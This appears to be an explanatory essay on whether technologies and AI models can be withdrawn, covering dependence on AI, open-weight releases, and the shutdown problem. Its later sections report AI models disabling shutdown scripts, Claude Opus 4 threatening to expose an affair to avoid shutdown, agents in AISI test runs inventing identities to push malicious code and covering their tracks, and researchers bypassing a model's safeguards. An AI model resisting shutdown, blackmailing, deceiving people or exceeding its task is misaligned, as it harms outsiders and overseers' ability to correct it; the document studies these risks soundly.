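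As with the AI break-ins of 2026, much depends on whether people can finish the repair in time. If geoengineering stopped, they would have several months before the harm began. A hospital that loses electricity may have only seconds, which is why hospitals have generators that start automatically. A replacement that quick can make a technology safe to depend on despite the short deadline. If nobody alive knows how to replace a technology, depending on it can be dangerous even when the deadline is long.

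The size of the dependence also matters, and it can grow without anyone noticing. In a world held at a steady 1.5°C, people would see little sign in the weather that the hidden warming had doubled, though climate scientists could at least calculate the hidden warming from the carbon dioxide in the air.

### Depending on AI

Most people use AI models that run on a company's servers. If the company turns off the servers and the model doesn't try to prevent this, the model stops within seconds and leaves no residue that has to decay. The harm from stopping would come from what its users had given up while they were using it.

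If an accountancy firm starts using AI agents to prepare tax returns and loses them after six months, the staff go back to their old methods and work late for a while. After ten years with the agents, the people who knew the old methods have retired, the firm has five times as many clients, and nobody has read the software that the agents wrote to connect its records. That software is rather like the warming that geoengineering hides, because it causes no trouble while the agents maintain it and the amount grows every year.

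Skills may fade much faster than that. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 on doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. Before they had AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients. After they began using it, they found one in only 22.4 percent of the patients they examined without it. A few months of AI help may have made experienced doctors worse at working alone, but the study was not a randomised trial, so a heavier workload or a change in the patients might explain part of the drop.

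AI use is growing quickly. Fewer than 4 percent of American firms told the Census Bureau in late 2023 that they used AI to produce goods or services. By 2026 about a fifth did, though part of the increase came from the Bureau broadening its question. In October 2025 OpenAI said that 800 million people used ChatGPT each week. These figures don't measure how much people depend on AI. If it were switched off, someone who asks a chatbot for recipes would barely miss it, but an airline that schedules its crews with AI might strand thousands of passengers.

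At present most AI users could switch to another supplier in an afternoon. Several companies sell models of similar ability, much as several countries might keep spare aircraft for geoengineering, and older models could serve as a stopgap. These backups work well if one company goes bankrupt or has a fire, but badly if the reason for stopping applies to every supplier, for example if researchers discover that all the most capable models share a dangerous flaw. The backups would then have to stop too, and governments would have to choose between accepting a known danger and suddenly losing services that their economies needed.

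A small accident of this kind happened in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within about an hour and a half, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand, and Delta Air Lines took several days to recover. The harm was reversible largely because people who knew how to fix the computers were still employed.

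### Gradual disempowerment

A society that relied on AI for most of its work might also lose the power to decide whether to stop using it. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this could happen without a robot uprising or a sudden increase in AI abilities.

The paper argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. A company has to pay workers and please customers. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate, so it has a reason to keep them reasonably content. If AI can do the work more cheaply, companies and governments have less reason to serve people. The paper compares this with states that live on oil revenue, which can often ignore their citizens because they don't need their taxes.

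Competition would make it hard to avoid replacing people with AI. A firm that kept its human managers would lose business to one that replaced them, and a country that kept human generals might fear one that didn't. People's losses of influence would also reinforce one another. People with less economic power have less influence over laws, and those laws then do less to protect their economic position. Eventually people might still hold elections and own shares but have no real influence over what happened, and no way to get it back. Kulveit and colleagues considered this a possible existential catastrophe.

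The argument is plausible about incentives but less convincing about the outcome. People can also influence governments in ways that don't depend on their usefulness. Pensioners pay little tax on wages and don't serve in the army, yet politicians in most democracies work hard to win their support because they vote. If AI systems did what their users wanted, they could also warn people that they were losing control and help them organise against it. Defenders of the argument can reply that pensioners live among millions of workers whose cooperation the state still needs, and that no large democracy has tried doing without workers altogether. The oil states offer some support for the argument, but Norway has plenty of oil and a healthy democracy, which it built before it found the oil. Strong institutions may survive the change if they are in place beforehand.

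Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a related path to disaster. Most discussion of extinction from AI concerns what she calls decisive risk, a single abrupt event such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. She contrasts this with accumulative risk, in which smaller harms such as misinformation, loss of privacy, biased decisions and economic disruption interact over a long period and weaken society's ability to absorb shocks. Eventually another shock, perhaps one that society could have survived earlier, causes an irreversible collapse.

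This resembles the double catastrophe, in which an outside shock follows a hidden weakness. A war that cut off data centres might only be expensive today, but it could be far worse for a society that had forgotten how to run its power grid and hospitals without them. However, climate modellers can estimate how much warming a given haze is masking, while nobody has a comparable measure of resilience lost to AI, and Kasirzadeh leaves open where the critical threshold would lie. Her hypothesis is therefore hard to test, and almost any bad news about AI could seem to confirm it.

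### Is it any worse than depending on electricity?

People have depended on machines for a long time without disaster. Nearly every city would become uninhabitable within weeks if the electricity went off for good. Without factory-made nitrogen fertiliser, the world's farms could feed perhaps half the present population. Hardly anyone proposes giving up either, and most people would think both have made life much safer. When Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025, engineers had restored nearly all of it by the next morning. On this view, dependence on AI is a normal result of a useful technology succeeding, and the sensible response is to build backups.

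This is a good answer to anyone who treats dependence itself as the catastrophe. It also applies to much of what AI is likely to do. A translation service or a spam filter can become indispensable without doing harm, like a lift in a tall building.

The comparison with electricity is less convincing for work that involves judgement. Engineers could restore the Iberian grid because they understood it and could decide what to do while it was down. If AI systems ran the grid and had also replaced the engineers, a failure of those systems would cut off the power and leave nobody able to restore it. Electricity has also never taken over the work of ministers or judges, so a country that depends completely on its power stations can still vote to close them.

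Practice would help with part of this. Hospitals test their generators regularly, and a firm could similarly have its staff work without AI for a few days each year, which would preserve some skills and show which tasks nobody could still do. The doctors in the Polish study might have benefited from something similar. But practice would do little about the loss of power that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because workers whose labour nobody needs can't gain leverage by threatening to strike, even if they keep their skills.

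## Whether knowledge and AI models can be taken back

A society can stop using a technology and still know how to start again. Four months after the New Hampshire meeting of June 1973, *A DNA danger* (Dixon, 1973) in the British weekly The Spectator described a warning from the biologist Edward Ziff, who had much the same fears about spliced DNA as Berg's committee set out the following July. Dixon added that the technique would help anyone designing biological weapons. "The new knowledge cannot be unlearned," he wrote, though he hoped scientists could keep it under control.

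Whether AI or another dangerous invention can be taken back depends on whether people want to remove a product, the means of making it, or the knowledge that it can be made. A company can withdraw a product if it can find the copies, as happened with StarLink maize. The equipment, materials and trained people needed to make a product take longer to remove, but a government can close a factory, and the staff will eventually retire.

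The knowledge that something is possible is practically permanent. The designers of the atomic bomb could not be sure it would work until they tested one in July 1945. Three weeks later, the bombing of Hiroshima showed every government in the world that such a weapon was possible. Later builders no longer had to fear wasting their money on something impossible, but they still had to learn how to build a bomb.

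### Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that people could lose the means of making the bomb while still remembering that it works. Their argument depends on a distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge, by their definition in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, can be put into words or symbols and passed on "by impersonal means". Tacit knowledge is what someone knows but hasn't written down, and perhaps couldn't, like a baker's feel for dough. People mostly learn it by working beside someone who already has it.

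MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded from the history of nuclear weapons and the recollections of their designers that tacit knowledge is crucial to designing them. If design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, the skill would die with the people who had it. Nuclear weapons would then be uninvented in the limited sense that anyone who later wanted a bomb would have to reinvent part of it rather than simply copy it.

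Fogbank, a secret material in an American submarine warhead, shows that this kind of loss can happen. The factory that made it closed around 1990. When the government needed more in the 2000s, it had few records of the process, and nearly all the experts had left. The new batches didn't work. Engineers eventually found that the old process had depended on an impurity in one of the ingredients, which the original makers had not known was important. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the problem had delayed the warhead's refurbishment by about a year and cost $69 million. The United States had lost the knowledge, but it could afford to relearn the process within a few years.

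Designing a crude bomb may need less tacit knowledge. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes the Nth Country Experiment, which the Livermore weapons laboratory in California ran in the 1960s. Three physicists who knew nothing about weapons and had access only to unclassified information took about three years to produce a design that the laboratory thought credible. They didn't have to build it, so they avoided the casting and machining that require much of the practical skill. But the Hiroshima bomb was simple enough that the United States used it without testing the design first. A country that lost its designers might therefore be unable to make compact missile warheads but still able to make a crude bomb.

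Skill may not be the main obstacle to building nuclear weapons. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, lists other things a country would need, including enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, money and somewhere to test. Half of a stock of plutonium remains after 24,000 years, so it far outlasts the people who design the weapons. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats disarmament as dismantling a whole system of materials, skills and institutions. On this view irreversibility is a matter of degree, because a state that has only dismissed its designers can rearm sooner than one that has also closed its plants and diluted its uranium.

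The writer Jonathan Schell held that nobody could erase the knowledge of how to make nuclear weapons. Some people find this reassuring, because disarmed states could still deter one another by threatening to rebuild. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back* quotes Christopher Ford, a former American arms-control official, who replied that such knowledge can be "terribly hard to re-learn" after a long break. If Ford is right, disarmament would be harder to reverse, but the first state to rebuild might have a nuclear monopoly for years.

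People can also abandon a technology without forgetting it. Common Dreams' *Not Stuck with Nuclear Weapons* gives the example of Project Orion, a plan to propel a rocket with a series of nuclear explosions. The idea is still in libraries, but nobody is building the rocket. Orion shows that people don't always do what they know how to do. But nobody gave up much by abandoning it, whereas the only state with nuclear weapons, or the only company with a very capable AI, would have a large advantage over everyone else.

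### What is still hard to get

The basic methods of gene splicing, solar geoengineering and AI have all been published, so access to them depends mainly on skills and physical things. This makes some control possible. Vermeer (2024) concluded in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* that governments have found physical things much easier to govern than information.

Practical skill is still a barrier in biology. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and several trained scientists, but the anthrax it sprayed from a building in Tokyo in 1993 was a harmless vaccine strain. Nobody is known to have caught the disease.

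But obtaining a virus has become easier because companies now make DNA to order. In 2018 a Canadian team reported that it had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA for about $100,000. The smallpox genome is public too, so destroying the last two freezer stocks would not guarantee that the virus was gone for good.

Most large DNA suppliers compare orders with lists of dangerous sequences, though in 2025 few countries required them to. Unlike a secret, screening can be improved after it fails. Bruce Wittmann and colleagues reported in 2025 that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software missed many of them. Suppliers then updated the software, and it caught most of the redesigned toxins.

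Little about solar geoengineering is secret, but it would be very hard to carry out. Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner concluded in 2018 that no existing aircraft could carry enough material to a height of 20 kilometres. A country would have to design a new aircraft, build a fleet and keep it flying for decades. Other governments would probably notice years before the programme had much effect. An American start-up has been releasing balloons of sulphur dioxide since 2022, with no measurable effect on the climate.

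Training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips (most of them made by one Taiwanese company), as much electricity as a town uses, and engineers whose know-how is partly tacit. If every developer closed and deleted its models, anyone starting again thirty years later would have to relearn a good deal, much as MacKenzie and Spinardi expected with nuclear weapons.

Their argument doesn't work for a finished model. An expert hacker's skill is largely tacit and takes years to teach. A model's similar skill is stored in a computer file, which someone can copy in an afternoon without understanding it. Running the copy also takes a tiny fraction of the chips and power that training took.

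### The gene-edited babies of 2018

When many people can do something, preventing it depends on all of them holding back. In December 2015, the organisers of an international summit in Washington said it would be irresponsible to create a pregnancy from an edited embryo until the safety questions were answered and society broadly agreed. Chinese guidelines prohibited it. But fertility clinics and gene-editing laboratories were already common.

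In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. A third edited child was born the following year. He had tried to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells, hoping to copy a natural variant that protects some people. His edits didn't match that variant, and one of the twins kept an unedited copy of the gene, so she probably gained little protection. The fathers had HIV, but clinics could already safely prevent them from passing it on.

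Scientists around the world condemned the experiment. A Chinese court found that He Jiankui's team had forged ethics documents, and in December 2019 it sentenced him to three years in prison. None of this could undo the edits, which the children may pass to their own children. The punishment may still have discouraged others, since nobody is known to have repeated the experiment. However, some American start-ups announced in 2025 that they were working towards embryo editing.

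A consensus among many independent groups is fragile even if each of them is very likely to respect it. If $n$ groups each have a probability $p$ of breaking it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If 100 groups each independently had a 1 percent chance of publishing a discovery, the chance that at least one did would be 63 percent. Far fewer companies can train a leading AI model, but publishing one is legal and often good for business. If ten companies each independently had a 20 percent chance of publishing a model with a given capability, the chance that at least one did would be 89 percent.

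### Suspending Claude Fable 5

If an AI model is hosted, meaning it runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can suspend or retire it for everyone at once.

Anthropic suspended two of its AI models in June 2026. On 9 June it had released Claude Fable 5, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small number of trusted security partners. On Friday 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Willison's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the order arrived at 5.21 that afternoon, covered even its own foreign employees, and gave no specific details of the security concern. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for all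 users.

The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again on 1 July.

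This recall was far quicker and more complete than any food company could manage. But it couldn't take back what users had obtained in the first three days, and it didn't make the flagged ability any rarer. Anthropic reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit. The models tested included Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot, a Chinese company that usually publishes its models' weights. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the finding, but the government lifted the controls after reviewing the evidence with the company.

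### Publishing a model's weights

The French company Mistral stopped offering its small model Mistral 7B as a hosted service on 30 March 2025, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Mistral AI*. Mistral had published the model's weights, so anyone can still download and run it, and the company cannot take back the copies people already have.

In autumn 2026 Mistral published the weights of a far larger model, Mistral Large 4. The Russian-language report *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026) gives its size as a trillion parameters, or individual weights. Mistral claims that the model refuses 96.6 percent of harmful requests in three standard tests, the highest rate for any open model. But the company warns that the download doesn't include the safeguards that run on Mistral's own servers, so organisations that host the model have to provide their own.

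According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to watch for misuse on other people's machines, ban users, fix weak safeguards in every copy or withdraw the model. Users can also remove the model's built-in safeguards, often easily. For models with dangerous abilities, AISI calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible".

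Licences do little to stop criminals, who are unlikely to worry about breaching them. Moonshot released the weights of a newer model, Kimi K3, in summer 2026 under a licence that requires certain large businesses to sign a separate agreement, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The article also reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks when British and American government testers asked it to.

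A developer can at least delay publishing a model while people look for problems. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that Z.ai was giving GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners in controlled environments. By October the model was available with open weights, and Z.ai could no longer reverse the release.

### How far open models lag behind

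If a company withholds a dangerous model, other people lack its abilities only until somebody publishes an equally capable one. Recent estimates of this lag range from about four to eight months.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared the best open and closed models on each day from January to late May 2026, using an index that combines many tests. It found that open models lagged by four months on average, slightly longer than the three months it had found for 2023 to 2025. Epoch counted an open model as caught up if the remaining difference could plausibly be due to chance. When it required the open model to score higher, the lag was six months.

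Scores on hacking tasks are more relevant to misuse than a general index. AISI found that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on short hacking tasks as closed models from four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched a model nearly seven months older. Through most of 2025, AISI had found open models lagging closed ones by six to ten months. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking at six to seven months.

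Other estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports an overall figure of eight months from the US government's AI testing centre. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which makes the case for open models, gives about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

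The lower figures are probably too low. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their makers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. *How far behind are open models* suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Companies also keep some of their best closed models to themselves, so Epoch's comparison can't include them.

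The lag also depends on a few companies continuing to publish. AISI warned that its results don't predict whether open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

A lag of half a year gives defenders some time to prepare. If the developer of a closed model lets them use it first, they can find and fix holes in their software before attackers have a similar tool. Half a year may be enough for a company that updates its software automatically, but a hospital may keep a scanner with old software for ten years. The fixes can also help attackers. Epoch reported in late October that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates.

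### The falling cost of a fixed capability

Withholding would eventually stop working even if nobody published any weights, because it keeps getting cheaper to train a model of a given ability. Suppose this costs $C_0$ today and the cost falls by a factor of $g$ each year. A group with a budget of $B$ can afford it after

$$t = \frac{\ln(C_0/B)}{\ln g}$$

years. The table shows the wait for a capability that costs $100 million today.

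| Budget | Cost halves each year | Cost falls threefold each year | Cost falls tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 3.3 years | 2.1 years | 1.0 year |
| $1 million | 6.6 years | 4.2 years | 2.0 years |
| $100,000 | 10.0 years | 6.3 years | 3.0 years |

The middle column is a reasonable guess. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better methods halve the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year. Cheaper chips would add a little to that. The estimate has a wide margin of error and covers language models only up to 2023, so the tenfold column isn't absurd either.

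Publication shortens the wait, because people who download a model pay nothing for its training. A company that withholds a model today therefore delays most people's access to a comparable one by roughly half a year. The delay would last several years only if every other company able to train such a model also held back, and even then it would be much shorter for a wealthy state than for a small criminal group.

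The cost of using a model is falling too. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model released five months later, cost $0.28. The gap was much smaller for another pair, with Opus 4.6 at $15.17 and GLM-5.2 at $6.12. These are list prices, which companies may set below cost to attract customers. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* reports that the cost of running open models fell six- to fiftyfold in three years, or roughly 1.8- to 3.7-fold a year.

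UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* (2026) reports that the average price paid on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, fell by 83 percent between January and November 2026. But customers may have moved to cheaper models, so this doesn't show how fast the price of a given level of ability fell.

Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card matched the leading models from a year or less earlier. Controlling data centres would therefore not stop people from running these small models.

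### For and against open weights

The suspension of Fable 5 suited people worried about misuse, but it also meant that users all over the world lost a tool on a Friday evening because one government ordered it. The more a society depends on AI, the more power anyone who can switch it off has. People who have downloaded a model can keep using it if its maker goes bankrupt, changes its terms or receives such an order. Open weights therefore reduce the harm from a sudden stop, but they also make a deliberate recall impossible.

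Open models also let hospitals use AI without sending records to another company, and let researchers examine a model's internal workings, which some safety research requires. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster building speech models for Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. It also describes East African farmers who use a model on their phones to diagnose cassava disease without a signal. If a handful of companies controlled all capable AI, they would decide who could do such things and on what terms.

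People disagree more about defence. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a French non-profit, considers this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Both may be right about different victims, since Hugging Face has engineers who can start using a new model during an attack and most hospitals don't.

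The danger from publishing a model doesn't always last, even though misusers keep their access for ever, which is the main argument against publishing. OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for nine months in 2019 because it feared misuse, but today hardly anyone would think its permanent availability harmful. An open model that is good at hacking should also become less dangerous as people fix the security flaws it can find, though computers that nobody updates will stay vulnerable.

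This reasoning is much weaker for biology. If a model could guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus, it might be almost as useful for that purpose ten years later, because human immune systems can't be updated the way software can. Vaccines take months to develop even when everything goes well, and longer to reach most people. A developer would have to find out whether its model had this ability before publishing the weights, since it could do very little about it afterwards.

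## AI systems that could resist correction

People trying to withdraw a published model have to deal with everyone who holds a copy. If the model is a capable agent with goals, it may also try to prevent its withdrawal. Nothing in the history of gene splicing or weather modification is like this. Bacteria, for example, can't anticipate that a doctor will prescribe an antibiotic. People who consider AI the more dangerous technology usually give this difference as their main reason.

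A "goal" here means an outcome that a system reliably steers towards, changing its methods when one fails. A chess program has the goal of checkmate in this sense, though hardly anyone thinks it is conscious.

### The argument for loss of control

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, raised the possibility in a 1951 talk, saying that thinking machines would soon outstrip human abilities and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". In a BBC radio talk the same year, he mentioned the obvious countermeasure of turning off the power at strategic moments. In 1960 the American mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that if people can't interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want.

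The current form of the argument has roughly six steps.

1. Companies will build AI agents that pursue goals over long periods and plan better than people do.
2. Training may give an agent goals that differ from the ones its developers intended.
3. Staying in operation, with its goals unchanged, would help an agent achieve almost any goal.
4. An agent that recognises this has a reason to stop people from switching it off or retraining it.
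5. The more capable the agent is, the more likely its resistance is to succeed.
6. Repair needs someone able to carry it out, and successful resistance could leave nobody in that position.

If all six are true, a single mistake in training could do harm that nobody could ever undo.

Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed in 2022 how training can produce the wrong goal. They trained an agent to collect a coin in a simple video game, where the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end. Collecting the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward in training, so the researchers could not have told from the agent's scores which goal it had learned.

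Instrumental convergence is the claim that staying in operation serves most goals. A chess program protects its queen because it usually needs the queen to win, although nobody programmed it to value the queen for its own sake. Similarly, a robot can't fetch coffee if someone has switched it off, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off even without a survival instinct.

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher, proved a version of the fourth step in 2024. In a simplified form, suppose that someone will press an agent's off switch with probability $g$ if the agent does nothing, and that the agent can reduce this to $f$ by interfering. Let $U$ be the value the agent assigns to staying on, and $P$ the value it assigns to being off. If interfering has a cost $c$, an agent that maximises expected value will interfere when

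$$(g-f)(U-P) > c.$$

When interference takes no effort, even the slightest preference for staying on satisfies the inequality. More capable systems satisfy it more easily, because a better hacker can reduce $f$ further and with less effort.

### Extinction and permanent loss of control

People may still find a way to repair almost any harm later, as they are slowly doing with the ozone hole. Human extinction is the extreme case of irreversibility because nobody would be left to attempt a repair.

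A permanent loss of control would leave people alive but unable to repair the damage. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, and many colleagues warned in *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (2024) of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". The word "irreversible" makes this a stronger claim than saying that people might lose control, because people have often lost control of their affairs and regained it.

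Suppose that after an AI takeover people had a 1 percent chance of regaining control each year. If that yearly chance stayed the same, they would have a 63 percent chance of regaining control within a century, and would almost certainly do so eventually. The loss can be permanent only if the yearly chance keeps falling. If it started at 2 percent and halved every ten years, the chance that people would never regain control would be about two in three.

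There are reasons to think $r$ might fall. Unlike human tyrants, software doesn't age, and an AI system that ran its own power stations and factories would not depend on soldiers or anyone else staying loyal. But no present system is close to running its own factories. Chips wear out, and making new ones takes thousands of companies and many people. An AI system that took control before it could replace those people would have to keep them working, which would give them some power over it.

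People would also have to prepare for some repairs in advance, since they might not be able to improvise them. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that governments help protect model weights from theft and that developers build security into their systems from the start.

### Would an agent listen to a request?

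Thornley's result concerns an agent that nobody has asked to stop. David Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that a request to stop would change the agent's calculation, because the agent would learn something from it.

To see how this could work, suppose an agent values a successful plan at 100, a catastrophe at −10,000 and being switched off at zero. It initially puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 percent, so carrying on is worth about 90. Then its operators ask it to stop. If they would ask in 90 percent of the cases that were heading for catastrophe and in only 1 percent of the harmless ones, the request raises the chance of catastrophe to

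$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.001}{0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.999} \approx 8\%.$$

Carrying on is now worth about −735, and the agent does better by shutting down.

This works only if the agent counts a catastrophe for people as bad. An agent that cared about nothing except collecting coins would learn from the request that people disapproved of it, but would have no reason to mind. Thorstad answers that people who make the argument need to show that training would produce such extreme indifference. He argues that an agent that doesn't always do what its developers intended is still very different from one that would cause extinction after an emphatic warning.

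The dog is a poor comparison in one respect, since people have bred dogs for thousands of years and could overpower most of them. But Thorstad has found a real gap in the argument. It is easy to believe that a trained agent's goals will be somewhat wrong, but the argument works only if those goals give people's survival almost no weight.

Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to fill part of this gap in 2023. They considered an agent in a situation unlike anything in its training, where it can either shut down or move to other states that might bring rewards. Many different sets of goals would have produced the same perfect behaviour in training. If the agent is equally likely to have learned any of them, it is at least as likely to favour carrying on as shutting down. When it can reach many other states, far more of the possible sets of goals favour carrying on, so the agent is very unlikely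 to shut down.

Thorstad objects to the assumption that all these goals are equally likely. Someone who has learned not to steal a garden snake will not steal an albino snake, even if they have never seen one. Today's models also apply what they have learned to new cases, though imperfectly, so he is right that the theorem is weak evidence about them. But the coin experiment shows that an agent can also apply the wrong lesson in a new situation, so developers still have to find out which lesson their agents have learned.

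Some researchers want to remove the motive for resistance. Thornley proposed training agents to have no preference between a shorter and a longer run, so that they would gain nothing by preventing a shutdown. Carissa Cullen and colleagues tried this in 2026 with agents that collect coins on a small grid, and it worked well there. But this indifference can make agents less effective. In Thorstad's example, an agent can stop after two moves and collect one coin, or press a button that gives it three extra moves and collect two. A normal agent learns to press the button, but an indifferent one presses it only about half the time. The number of coins it misses grows without limit as more are placed within reach of the longer run. A company might reject such a loss in ordinary office work, but it could be well worth accepting for a system that might otherwise be impossible to stop.

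### The shutdown experiments

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research tested whether AI models would allow themselves to be shut down. They gave thirteen leading models a series of math problems, and each model had to run a command to fetch the next problem. Partway through, a message warned that running the command again would shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it answered more problems after that, which it typically did by disabling the shutdown script.

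According to Thorstad, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted being shut down between 88 and 95 percent of the time. When the researchers added an instruction to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to zero in GPT-5 and 2 percent in o3, but only to 72 percent in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 percent after they told it that shutting down took priority over every other instruction.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment, which the company's researchers ran mainly on its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their test was stricter because the model passed only if it ran the command on its next turn. Each row of the table covers about 1,000 runs.

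| Conditions for Gemini 2.5 Pro | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Clear instruction that shutdown takes priority over the task | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown only after the task is finished | 100% |

Many of the failures were fairly innocent. Without a warning, the model often tried to save its work or hand in its answers early. Even when instructed to allow the shutdown, it sometimes tried to rename the shutdown script or stop it from running. Its written reasoning referred to the need to finish the task or avoid losing progress, and sometimes to the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under the clearest instructions, in about 500 runs.

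The DeepMind team concluded that ambiguous instructions had caused the resistance, and that the experiment was poor evidence of a survival drive. They saw a risk of accidents, in which neither the user nor the model intends harm. A critic commenting on the post replied that disabling an off switch to finish a task is what instrumental convergence predicts. Another commenter distinguished that from a general habit of self-preservation, which would show up whatever the task, and saw no evidence of such a habit in the experiment. Palisade's researchers had not claimed to find a survival drive.

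Palisade and the DeepMind team agree on more than the headlines suggested. The argument that people could lose control of AI doesn't depend on AI having a survival drive, because a system could resist being stopped in order to finish an ordinary task. Reassuringly, the experiments also show that several leading models put a clear instruction to stop ahead of finishing the task. But the result depended heavily on wording, which is less reassuring. In the DeepMind team's tests, Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well than the team's own.

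A model with a perfect score in 1,000 runs could also have a failure rate of up to about 0.3 percent. As Thorstad points out, nobody's survival was at stake in the mathematics problems, so the tests can't show what a model would do if people asked it to stop causing a disaster.

In an earlier, higher-stakes test in 2025, Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 access to a fictional company's emails. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. The model often threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. In one version, it did so in 55 percent of runs where its written reasoning treated the situation as real, and in 6.5 percent of runs where it concluded that it was being tested. The researchers deliberately removed most gentler options, so these figures don't estimate how often a model would make such threats in a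 real office.

### The live-internet runs of July 2026

A year later, AI agents tried to deceive real people during a hacking exercise at AISI, the British government's testing institute, according to its *Incident Report*. The testers ran the exercise 122 times on two simulated networks, using seven models. They had left internet access open so that the agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

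In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations, or otherwise outside the exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the actions were part of one long effort by a single agent, so the fraction of Mythos 5 runs with such actions is not a reliable guide to how the model usually behaves.

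That agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When somebody questioned the code publicly, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under another name. The maintainer refused the code. Elsewhere, an agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

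AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within an hour. The institute found no evidence that anyone had been harmed, but admitted that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided because people were alert.

The agents were trying to complete the exercise. In some runs a faulty prompt led them to believe they couldn't do so within the rules, and nobody had told them not to deceive outsiders. AISI didn't think this fully explained their behavior, because some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed. It also couldn't tell to what extent the agents understood that their targets were real.

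The runs are the best evidence so far that an AI agent can respond to human opposition by changing its plan. This agent looked for a way round a sceptical reviewer, whereas a gene drive stops copying itself in a mosquito that is resistant to it. The runs provide no evidence that agents can keep people from switching them off. The agents did not try to break out of the test environment or attack AISI's own systems, and they stopped when AISI ended the runs.

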